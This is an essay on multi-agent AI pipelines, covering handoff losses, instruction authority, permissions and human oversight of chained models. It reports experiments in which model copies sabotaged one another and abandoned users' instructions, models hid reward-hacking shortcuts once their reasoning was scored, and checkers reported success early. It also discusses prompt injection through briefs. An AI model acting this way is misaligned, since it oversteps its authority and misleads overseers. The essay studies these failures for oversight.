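In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents*, by Diane Sarkis, advised companies to merge many of their subagents back into one agent. It describes large organisations where each team builds an agent for its own product and an orchestrator directs requests to these agents, so the system ends up resembling the company's organisation chart. Sarkis recommends a single agent with "skills", which are reusable prompts that the agent loads when it needs them. The agent already has the whole conversation, so no model has to write a brief.

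The main argument is that handoffs lose information. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026), also from Anthropic, explains why this matters in shopping. A customer who wants to return something may refer to an earlier order, the current basket and an item in the catalogue in one conversation, and a subagent for returns would need all of that. Each handoff may leave some of it out, can multiply the tokens used and adds seconds to the reply.

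Other problems come from how companies divide the work. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German news site's summary of the October article, lists overlapping subagents with no clear owner, contradictory rules that different teams add to a shared prompt, and tests that cover each team's part but not the final answer. One Anthropic customer with about a dozen specialist subagents found it hard to give users a consistent experience. Sarkis also argues that newer models no longer need much of this structure. In many proposed designs, one clear standing prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would cover most uses.

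The evidence for these claims is thin. According to the October article, a single agent with skills "frequently outperformed" both a system of subagents and a single agent with one long prompt, often at lower cost. It cites the guide by Shazal and Koen, who wrote in September that the single agent had "consistently" done better. "Frequently" and "consistently" describe the same comparisons, and neither passage gives scores, the number of companies or how the test tasks were chosen. The most specific result in KIberblick's summary is that one unnamed customer found a single agent about twice as fast as its earlier system.

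These are a vendor's own accounts of its work with customers. Companies whose subagents worked well may have had less reason to ask for help, so the accounts may make subagents look worse than they are. Anthropic's commercial interest in the advice is mixed. It charges by the token, and the advice would reduce the number of tokens per task, but the advice also favors skills, a feature Anthropic promotes.

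Sarkis would keep subagents in three situations: when a single agent measurably gets worse as its context fills up, when several tasks can run in parallel in contexts that can be discarded afterwards, and when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. Shazal and Koen give deep research as an example. For a regulated service with its own agent, such as a pharmacy, they instead suggest handing over the conversation so that the customer deals with that agent directly. They warn that quality drops with every exchange if the orchestrator relays the messages.

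The October advice overlaps with Anthropic's earlier guidance. Anthropic still cites its research system as a good use of subagents, and its earlier guide already said that some teams had spent months building elaborate systems before finding that a better prompt for one agent worked as well. That guide recommends dividing work by the information it requires, so the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests. In one experiment with separate agents for planning, coding, testing and reviewing, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Checking is an exception, because a checker can run tests without knowing how another agent wrote the code. But checkers often report success after one or two tests, so Anthropic advises telling them explicitly to run the full set.

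Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (April 2026) recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents. This advice is for teams that have already decided they need more than one agent, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the October article. It also warns that when one subagent discovers something another needs, the orchestrator has to notice and pass it on, and that important details often disappear after several such handoffs.

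Taken together, the guides fit the controlled comparisons, in which delegation helped most with broad research.

### Classifying failures in run records

Builders describe the failures they remember. Cemri and colleagues (2025) more systematically collected records of seven popular multi-agent systems working on more than 200 tasks, and produced a taxonomy of failures called MAST. Six expert annotators took part, and the team refined its definitions by repeatedly testing whether different people gave the same run the same labels.

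They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the annotators agreed and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. The result was 0.88, which is high. If they would agree by chance half the time, a result of 0.88 would mean that they agreed in 94% of cases. This shows that people who know the definitions can apply them consistently, but not that the label identifies what caused the failure. The team then built a system that uses a language model to assign the labels, so that they could classify more runs.

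The taxonomy has 14 types of failure in three categories. The table gives each category's share of the failures and its most common types.

| Category | Share | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 42% | Repeating steps (17%), disobeying the task's specification (11%), not knowing when to stop (10%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Acting against one's own reasoning (14%), not asking for clarification (12%), drifting off the task (7%) |
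| Task verification | 21% | Stopping too early (8%), missing or incomplete checks (7%), incorrect checks (7%) |

The first row includes agents that repeat a step or disobey their specification, which can happen even when the instructions are good, so its 42% is not necessarily the share of failures caused by bad instructions. The clearest faults at handoffs are in the second category: not asking for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Together they make up about 13% of the failures.

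The true share of faulty briefs could be higher, because none of the 14 failure types is specifically for cases where an agent correctly followed a wrong instruction. GPT-5's search for a song instead of a book would be hard to classify. An annotator might record it as a failure to ask for clarification or to check the answer, and the totals would then omit the mistaken brief.

The shares also depend on how the systems work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that agents in the systems behind MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace. Repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation, which together make up about 23% of the failures in MAST, depend on that sharing and do not arise when each agent has its own context. Separate contexts can produce a similar problem, though. Anthropic's subagents, for example, repeated one another's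 searches.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific types. A random sample of 50 runs contained every broad and narrower category and about 81% of the specific types, which suggests that a few hundred runs are enough to find the main categories. Poor information sharing was among the rarest types. This could mean that agents usually share what they should, or that omissions are hard to spot in a record. A reader can see a false statement in a message, but has to know what the sender knew to notice an omission.

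Using models to label failures adds uncertainty. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, three additional models judged the same final answers against the same correct answers and sometimes disagreed about the specific cause of failure. Failed runs often finish without an error message, so the judge has to infer what went wrong. A developer can use such labels to decide which records to read first, but small differences in how often each label appears mean little.

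### A chat model that writes prompts for an image generator

Many people have used a two-stage pipeline without knowing it, by asking a chatbot for a picture. After OpenAI added its image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, a user could ask for "a dog on a beach", and ChatGPT would write a longer description for DALL·E 3 to draw.

*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023), OpenAI's research paper on DALL·E 3, explains why a language model expands users' prompts before the image generator receives them. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 mostly on long, detailed captions written by a model, so it worked best with prompts of the same kind. Few users write that way, but a language model can easily expand a short request. The details it adds are guesses. If a user asks for a dog while picturing a black terrier and the language model specifies a golden retriever, the image can match the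 expanded prompt and still not be what the user wanted.

Some of the changes to users' requests were deliberate. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the rewriting also enforced the company's rules, for example by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms.

ChatGPT users could open a DALL·E 3 image to read the prompt that produced it, and developers who used the generator in their own software received the revised prompt along with the image. In the image tool OpenAI offered developers in 2025, a chat model also revised the prompt, and the tool returned the new wording. An app's developer decides whether its users see that wording. If they can't see it, a user who gets the wrong breed of dog can't tell whether the chat model added the breed to the prompt or the image generator chose it.

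## Whose authority an instruction carries when a model wrote it

When an image generator receives a prompt for "a golden retriever on a beach", nothing in the prompt shows that the user asked only for a dog. Executors in other pipelines have the same problem, and some of them have tools that can send emails, delete files or pay out money. A brief looks like an order from a person, but it was written by a model that may have misread the person or copied a sentence from a page that nobody meant as an instruction. In the complaints example, a customer might write, "Refund everything I've bought this year." If the orchestrator repeats this in a brief, the executor receives it in the same form as the employee's own wishes.

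In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping that a model will obey them. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, an independent guide to Anthropic's coding assistant, lists delegation and untrusted input among the tool's four main areas of risk. Soldani counts messages from other agents as untrusted input.

### How developers rank instructions

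Models often receive instructions that conflict, so developers rank the sources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, had six levels in its October 2025 version:

1. Root: rules in the Spec itself that nobody can override during a conversation.
2. System: rules from OpenAI that can vary with the product or the user's age.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever built the application.
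4. User: requests from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that a user can override by implication, as when a request to talk like a pirate permits swearing.
6. No authority: the model's own earlier messages, results from tools, and quoted text or attached files.

Each message has a level of authority that depends on its role, a label such as "developer" or "user" that the application attaches and the model can't change. The model is supposed to gather every instruction it can see, then set aside any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes.

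These labels apply only within one conversation, and a handoff starts a new one. If the software delivers each brief to the executor as a user message, a piece of text can gain or lose authority in the handoff.

| Text | Rank in the orchestrator's context | Rank in the brief |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request to sort complaints by cause | User | User |
| The orchestrator's guess that "cause" means what the customer blames | None | User |
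| A customer's demand for a refund | None | User if paraphrased, none if quoted |
| The developer's rule against promising refunds | Developer | User |

The orchestrator's guess and the customer's demand gain authority that nobody gave them. The developer's rule loses some authority, so a later user message could override it. Software can prevent that loss by sending the developer's rules to every executor separately. The orchestrator can keep the customer's demand at its proper rank by quoting it and attributing it to the customer. A guess is harder to mark because the orchestrator may not identify it as a guess.

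### The developers' rules for subagents

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models, uses "principals" to mean those whose instructions Claude should act on. These are Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers who build on Claude) and users, usually in descending order of trust. A party's role in the conversation determines whether it is an operator or a user, so a model can be either. A Claude that directs subagents is "acting as an operator and/or user for each of the Claude subagents". Whatever the subagents return counts as conversational input, like search results and shared documents, and Claude should treat any instructions in it as information.

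The orchestrator therefore has authority over the executor, but not the reverse. If an executor ends its table of couriers with "Now email every customer an apology", the orchestrator doesn't have to send the emails and should consider whether the employee would want them sent.

A brief's authority also has limits. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator like a fairly trusted employer, and to follow an unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. Claude should give less benefit of the doubt to instructions that could do more harm. By this standard, an executor should follow "Skip complaints from before March", even though it seems odd, but should need a reason to follow "Delete each complaint once you've labelled it".

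Claude should also be more cautious about messages that unlock behaviour than about messages that restrict it. If text in the user's part of the conversation is presented as coming from the operator, without confirmation, Claude would be right to give it only a user's level of trust, but it can follow a request to be more careful without checking the source. By the same reasoning, an executor could accept "Don't issue refunds" from any source but would need some evidence before acting on "The manager has approved these refunds."

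These rules determine how much authority the brief has as a whole, but the executor still has to distinguish the employee's sentences from those that came from a web page. Anthropic acknowledges that roles can be ambiguous in systems with several models and says it will probably provide more detailed guidance.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, too, what subagents send back has no authority, because tool results and models' own messages have none. The rules are more specific about how much an agent may do. A model may start subagents only if its instructions authorise it to. It must work within a scope agreed with the user, which covers the permitted subgoals, the acceptable costs and side effects, and when it must stop and ask. Every scope includes a time limit. A model that delegates must ensure that its subagents, and any that they start, "operate under the same scope" and respect later changes,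 including requests to stop.

A system can still exceed its scope when that scope is copied into each brief. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model proposes a total budget of $4,000 for a business trip to London. If it gives the flights to one subagent and the hotel to another, each with the same $4,000 limit, together they could spend $8,000. Somebody has to divide the budget or keep a single running total.

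Text with no authority of its own can also gain some from the user's intent. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the instruction files in the project. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 update clarified that models may treat relevant tool results as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The Spec advises a model to ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could do serious damage. In other cases, it should make its best guess and say so prominently in the answer. Trust also depends largely on the source, so an instruction file in the project folder deserves more than a stray file in the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none. An executor can apply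 this advice only if the brief records where each instruction came from.

OpenAI replaced the 2025 rules on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version has an updated chain of command and a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar. The 2025 rules are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though not to its exact wording. The new emphasis on intent is hard to apply in an executor that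 sees only a brief, because it can't act on intentions the orchestrator left out.

### Inherited permissions

Executors use rank to decide which instructions to follow, but their permissions determine what they can do. In Multi-agent, a test feature that developers can switch on when their software calls OpenAI's models, a root agent can start a tree of subagents and then combine their answers. According to OpenAI's documentation, the subagents "share the request's model and available tools", so permissions pass down to them.

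If the complaints request came with one tool for looking up orders and another for issuing refunds, every subagent would have both. The brief could include an instruction to the sorters not to issue refunds, but they would still have the refund tool. To rule out a mistaken refund, the developer could leave that tool out of the sorting request and handle refunds in a separate one.

Shared tools are consistent with OpenAI's rule that subagents work under the same scope. They fit less well with the security principle of least privilege, also mentioned in the Model Spec, that each part of a system should get only the access it needs. AOrchestra's orchestrator can follow that principle more closely because it chooses the tools for each executor. A person can do the same by setting the tools in one of Claude Code's saved files.

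Soldani argues that people most often lose control of agents by confusing written instructions with enforced limits. A sentence in a brief or a project file is only advice to the model. Permission rules and sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can reach) apply whether or not the model follows that advice. Users of Anthropic's Claude apps can set individual actions to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". If refunds need approval, a person sees each one before it happens, even when every model in the chain acts as if the employee has already agreed.

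### Tests of trust between agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports tests of how Claude models actually treat one another, as opposed to how written rules say they should. Most of the agents were equals with no orchestrator, so the results apply to briefs only by analogy.

In one test, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, in a setting it couldn't observe. It relied on partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener about the liar, but it could in principle identify it, because the false reports eventually contradicted honest ones. When the lying rate was higher, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy on the routes, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better.

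An executor that trusts its brief too much resembles the weaker listeners, but it is worse off because it often has one brief and no overlapping report. Even a sceptical model needs something to compare the brief with, such as the user's original request or the order records. The model may not use such evidence even when it has access to it, as the search for *The Calamity Club* showed.

The researchers also tested the opposite risk, that agents ignore a lone source that happens to be right. Groups of four agents discussed two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. The facts they all knew favored the worse option, but facts known to only one agent each showed that the other option was better. The researchers ran 400 discussions per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36%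 of the time, less than the 50% expected from random choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. People in groups also tend to discuss what everyone knows, and to hold back or drop a private fact once a consensus has formed.

An executor that trusts its brief too little can make the same mistake as these groups. Suppose the brief includes the employee's remark that "cause" means the department at fault. Nothing in the complaints supports this, so an executor that distrusts the brief might discard the one fact it couldn't have found itself. Too much deference can also lose information. An executor asked to look into couriers may find that the warehouse sent most of the parcels out late. If it answers only the question in its brief, or the orchestrator dismisses the finding, the employee never learns about it.

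Anthropic concludes that making models more or less suspicious of everything would only exchange one failure for the other. People adjust their trust to the source, helped by institutions such as courts, peer review and reputation. Agents have few equivalents, and a subagent that disappears after one task has no reputation to lose.

A third experiment involved no false reports. Researchers told three copies of a model to convert the same Python program to another language, but gave each copy a different target language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. The copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and disguised their own code as someone else's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with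 one copy locking the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although some copies had used force first.

Ranking the instructions wouldn't have settled this conflict, because each agent had received a single legitimate order in a separate conversation. The rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level helps only a model that can see both. An orchestrator could create a similar conflict by accident if it sent two executors to change the same file. An executor that assumes its brief covers everything the user wants may then mistake the other's work for sabotage. In many of the truces, the agents explained their conflicting orders, removed the harmful code and asked for a person to intervene. Some Mythos 5 agents went further and held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The losing agents then abandoned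 their users' instructions under an agreement that no user had approved.

### Copies that make the same choice

The three copies disagreed because they had different orders. With similar instructions, copies of one model tend to do the same thing. When 30 agents started work on a game at once, 18 of them created a separate line of development with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When another group was asked to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. In an experiment with a shared job queue, the agents kept sending requests, and one run ended with 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs.

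Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because their backgrounds will differ and they won't all be Claude. Subagents of one orchestrator are closer to the experimental conditions, since they often share a model and receive similar briefs. If one accepts a doubtful instruction, the others probably will too, so their agreement is weak evidence that the employee wanted it. Soldani reports that Claude Code can delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in a single run, so many copies could act on the same misreading.

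Giving one agent formal authority over the others didn't help much in the one test of this. Teams of agents built a fantasy game, and in some runs the researchers named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. These games were about as bad as those from teams without a leader, and the leader's judgment about what makes a game enjoyable was no better for having the title.

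### Obey, question or refuse

An executor that doubts its brief can follow it anyway, ask about it or decline. One argument for following it is that the orchestrator usually knows things the executor doesn't. Another is predictability, since developers can't easily manage a pipeline if each executor decides for itself which briefs to obey. OpenAI gave a broader reason in March 2026, saying that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

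Anthropic's constitution, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, generally favors relying on the model's judgment, as an employer relies on an experienced professional's. It accepts that clear rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, and says they make most sense where mistakes would be severe. The companies differ less about ordinary work than this suggests. Both want models to follow reasonable instructions, ask when instructions are really ambiguous and refuse to cause serious harm.

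Obeying the brief does little harm when the brief is right, but an obedient executor passes every mistake the orchestrator makes on to the user. It also finds only what it was sent to find. When Anthropic assigned separate Mythos Preview agents to particular parts of 15 software projects, they found 21 security flaws. A team that chose where to look found 266, though it used about four times as many tokens. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token, so the main drawback of the fixed assignments was that they left other areas unsearched.

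Whether a question is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *a* be the probability that the brief is faithful, as before, *h* the chance that a question exposes a bad one, *L* the loss from acting on it and *c* the cost of asking. Asking pays when

(1 − *a*)·*h*·*L* > *c*

Suppose one brief in 20 is bad, acting on it wastes 30 minutes, and asking the orchestrator about a brief takes one minute. If a question always exposes the mistake, asking about all 20 briefs takes 20 minutes and saves 30 on average. If the orchestrator repeats its misreading half the time, the same questions save only 15 minutes on average, so following every brief without asking takes less time. If the executor can tell which briefs are doubtful, it might ask about only four of the 20. This takes four minutes and, if the bad brief is among them, saves 15 on average even with the unreliable orchestrator.

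The loss is much larger when the action is hard to undo, such as a refund or a deletion, so an executor should ask more readily before taking one. But OpenAI warns that frequent requests for confirmation can train users to approve everything automatically, and Askell and Carlsmith list unnecessary questions on simple tasks among the faults of an overcautious model. If nobody is available to answer, the executor can follow OpenAI's advice to make its best guess and state the assumption clearly. That works only if the orchestrator passes the assumption on to the user, who normally sees only the final answer.

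Refusal prevents harm that neither a question nor a warning would stop in time. It also leaves the work undone, and Askell and Carlsmith insist that failing to help is never automatically the safe choice. They want a model that declines to say so openly and not pass off poor work as its best effort. This is especially important in a pipeline, where an orchestrator may take a deliberately weak answer for the best available and build on it. But an open refusal has no authority over the orchestrator, which can treat it as information, reword the brief and try another executor. This rescues the task if the refusal was mistaken, but if it was justified, the new wording may hide the detail that prompted it. Because the next executor may then not see the reason to refuse, a firm limit on dangerous actions has to come from the permissions.

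All three responses depend on the executor noticing a problem. GPT-5's brief about "The Night We Met" was clear, harmless and easy to carry out, so the executor had no reason to question or refuse it.

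## Whether people can check work that models hand to one another

The executor that searched for "The Night We Met" could not detect that its brief was wrong. A person who read the brief beside the user's list of titles might have asked where the word "song" came from. Models in a pipeline instruct each other in ordinary language, so people can read what passes between them, but views differ on how much this helps. One view is that small written steps make work easier to supervise, because a person can check each step separately. The other is that a chain of models produces more text than anyone will read and divides the responsibility for it, so nobody sees the whole job.

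### The case for small written steps

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) consider tasks whose results people can't judge directly, such as comparing two designs for a public transit system. Someone could instead ask which design costs more, which routes each serves badly and how often each would break down, then keep dividing those questions until they were simple enough to answer.

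Their training method, iterated amplification, builds on this:

1. A person receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the model answers the subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person combines the answers into a final one.
3. The model learns to predict the final answers that the person reaches with the copies' help.
4. The person starts again with the improved model, which can handle harder subquestions.

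The person only has to choose useful subquestions and combine the replies, not judge a complete answer to a hard question. Dividing the question this way can be inefficient, as long as the person and the copies of the model together do better than one copy alone.

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a fixed algorithm in the person's place. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that people can divide real problems. After training, the model also answers directly, without written steps, and may use a completely different method from the person's. Iterated amplification therefore supervises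 how a model learns, whereas a two-stage pipeline still produces written steps when it is in use.

*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, argues for keeping such steps in the working system. Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for dividing a long task into short ones that each make sense alone. Developers who supervise process check that each step is the right thing to do, while those who supervise outcomes adjust a system until its results score well. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because similar telescopes had succeeded. Supervising process can work when results arrive too late to learn from, as with the long-term effects of vaccines, and it gives the system no outcome score to game. *Thoughts on process based supervision* notes that the idea is now also called MONA,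 for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ought also expects strong pressure in the other direction, because developers can nearly always raise a score by training all the parts of a system together for the final result. The parts then lose the separate meanings that a person could check. Some pipelines already rely on outcomes. Nielsen and colleagues rewarded their Conductor for readable plans and correct final answers, and GEPA keeps a new prompt if its score rises. People can read the text that both methods produce, but neither method checks whether the instructions are sound.

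### More text, and nobody who sees all of it

Chains of models produce more text than single models do. In the tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues, teams with an orchestrator took nearly four times as many turns as single agents. The physicists who had agents translate a theorem into Lean used more than 2,300 model calls.

But a supervisor doesn't have to read everything. The 200 invented complaints come to about 60,000 words. If the orchestrator writes ten briefs of 150 words each, the employee can read them all in the time it takes to read five complaints, and may see from the first brief that the orchestrator has misunderstood "cause". The employee could check the results by looking at a random sample of labels. If one label in ten is wrong, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label.

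A harder problem is that nobody may see the work as a whole. In the Lean project, a program checked every step of every proof, but the agents still proved a narrower theorem than the physicists wanted. Two briefs can each look reasonable but together break a limit, for example if each lets an agent spend the whole travel budget. A harmful task can also look harmless when it is split into pieces. Even if others check each step carefully, somebody still has to compare the briefs with one another and with the original request.

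### Whether the answer depends on the steps

Reading a model's steps is useful only if they affect the result, and a model can write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether dividing the question reduces this problem. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and compared three methods.

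With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the model reasoned and answered in one context. With the second method, it wrote and answered subquestions, still in one context. With the third, factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context that didn't contain the original question, then used the list of answers to answer the original question. For example, to find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model could work out when The Shins formed in one context and when Paramore formed in another. Factored decomposition uses a same-model pair in which the model acts as its own orchestrator.

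To test whether the answers depended on the reasoning, the researchers had the model put a mistake into one step and continue from there, then checked whether the final answer changed. They also cut the reasoning short at different points and measured how much of it the model needed to reach the same answer. In a third test, they had the user suggest a wrong answer and measured how much accuracy fell. The written reasoning they examined never mentioned the suggestion, so a reader couldn't see what had caused any drop.

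| Measure | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Reliance on the full reasoning (higher means more) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Most of the increased response to planted mistakes came from the subquestion format, since the share of changed answers nearly tripled even when the model answered all the subquestions in one context. Using separate contexts made the bigger difference in the other two tests. If a call contains only a question about when The Shins formed, a hint about which band came first can't affect the answer.

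This isolation also lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary reasoning, or about 50 more wrong answers in 1,200. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, then asked it again without fixing it. A fresh context also keeps out useful hints as well as misleading ones. It would have excluded the employee's remark that "cause" means the department at fault.

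A model whose answers change more when mistakes are planted in the steps is easier to supervise but can be less reliable. Because its answers follow the steps, a person checking the steps can find mistakes that affect the answer. But a mistake that nobody finds is also more likely to make the answer wrong, as the wrong figures did in the financial reports.

Later research on single models is mixed. *RFEval (2026)* found that the faithfulness of stated reasoning varies widely between reasoning models and between tasks. Reinforcement learning can reduce faithfulness by rewarding correct answers even when the reasoning is incoherent. *Lie to Me (2026)* cites an experiment in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models, though the experiment used only one kind of misleading hint. It also cites evidence that a model can seem faithful but still be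 hard to monitor because it leaves key factors out of its reasoning. None of this research tests briefs directly, but a brief can have the same fault if it accurately states what to do but omits the assumption behind it.

### Whether agents follow the plans they write

A supervisor who approves a plan in advance relies on the agent to carry it out. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three open models did so. Each model wrote a plan, then was given the plan as text while it worked, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. A program checked whether every step it could match to an action took place in the planned order, allowing other actions in between.

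| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

In ten of the twelve combinations, the models followed fewer than half of their plans. They followed longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek followed 39% of plans with four or five steps, 10% of those with eight to ten and 6% of longer ones. The all-or-nothing rule would produce part of this decline by itself. An agent with an independent 85% chance of following each step would follow every step in 44% of five-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans.

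The rates are also approximate, because it isn't always clear whether a run followed its plan. Two people judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their kappa was 0.35, which implies they would have agreed on about 55 by chance. The program agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

An agent sometimes has good reason to depart from its plan. If the plan is to get a mug from the counter and the mug isn't there, the agent should look elsewhere. Other departures are failures. One plan was to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. The agent found the tomato, took it to the microwave and spent the rest of its 20 listed actions repeatedly opening, closing and using the microwave.

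Even when an agent follows a plan, the plan may not describe everything the agent did, because the test allows extra actions. For example, an executor that sorted the complaints in the planned order and also issued a refund would pass.

Judging the plan beforehand didn't help much either. Oota and colleagues had a separate model grade ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next, roughly as a supervisor does when approving plans in advance. The correlation between grade and success never exceeded 0.181, so the grades explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. DeepSeek's plans for the ordinary loop averaged 2.84, but it completed only 48% of the tasks. Average grades so close to the maximum left little room for a high correlation, and a person who knew the work might grade plans better, but a plan that reads well is still weak evidence that the job will succeed.

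Developers can have a program enforce the plan instead of leaving it in the context as advice. When a program passed subgoals to separate workers, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48% to 84% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on software issues. The program's log shows which steps it sent out and in what order, but doesn't prove that the executor did what each step required. DeepSeek finished every step of these ALFWorld plans in only 37% of tasks, so in many of its successes it left part of the plan undone.

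### What a brief conveys besides its plain meaning

A person can understand every word of a prompt without being able to predict its effect. Yang and colleagues found that phrases with nearly the same meaning can score very differently, and GEPA's inverted search produced a readable prompt that made the model fail most of the time. A reviewer can judge from the text whether a prompt describes the task correctly, but has to test it to find out how well it works.

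A brief can also mean more to the executor than to a human reader. One of the shortened prompts described earlier worked for Qwen2.5 32B but for none of the five other models. If training rewards short briefs between copies of one model, the copies might come to rely on wording that looks incomplete to people and other models. A supervisor could check for this by giving the brief to a different model and comparing the results.

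Models can pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in July 2025 for models that shared the same base. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a model prompted to have a preference, such as a liking for cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquires the preference. Amjith and colleagues found that an image generator that used the second model to process its prompts drew the preferred animal more often, though it didn't adopt a preferred colour or style.

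*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact (2026)* questions how general the effect is. In its tests with Qwen models, the preference weakened or disappeared when the standing prompt differed between training and testing.

In all of these experiments, the second model trained on the first one's output. Reading a brief doesn't change an executor's weights, so the results don't show that a brief alone could pass on a trait in this way. The results matter more to a company that trains its executor on text from an orchestrator with the same base model, because a person reading that text wouldn't notice the trait. Amjith and colleagues could identify the trait in nearly every trained model by examining the weights, which suggests that people may sometimes have to check the model instead of the text.

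Training can also make text less informative when the text itself affects the reward. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a model's written reasoning affected its reward. During the run, words associated with reward hacking (taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

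This applies to briefs only by analogy. If developers rewarded a prompt writer for briefs that reviewers liked, the writer might learn to leave out whatever reviewers object to, even if the executors kept doing it. Leaving things out of a brief is harder than leaving them out of a model's private reasoning, because a model can act on a thought it hasn't written down, but an executor with a fresh context has to be given its instructions. The risk is greater when the executor is a copy of the writer and would take the same shortcut without being told.

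### What a record of the chain needs

In iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues stored a transcript for each question:

*τ* = (*Q*, *Q*₁, *A*₁, …, *Q*ₖ, *A*ₖ, *A*)

Here *Q* is the question, each *Q*ᵢ is a subquestion with its answer *A*ᵢ, and *A* is the final answer. A reviewer could use such a transcript to find a badly chosen subquestion. When executors have tools, reviewers need a fuller record, because executors can then do things that never appear in their answers.

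| Entry in the record | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The user's request and later remarks, word for word | A brief that changed the task, as when a book became a song |
| Everything in each executor's context | A decision or rule that the executor never received |
| The source of each instruction | A customer's demand presented as the employee's wish |
| The model, its tools and its permissions | A sorting job that could also issue refunds |
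| Every action and its result | A blocked website that the executor didn't report |
| Checks, corrections and approvals, with names | A warning that nobody acted on |

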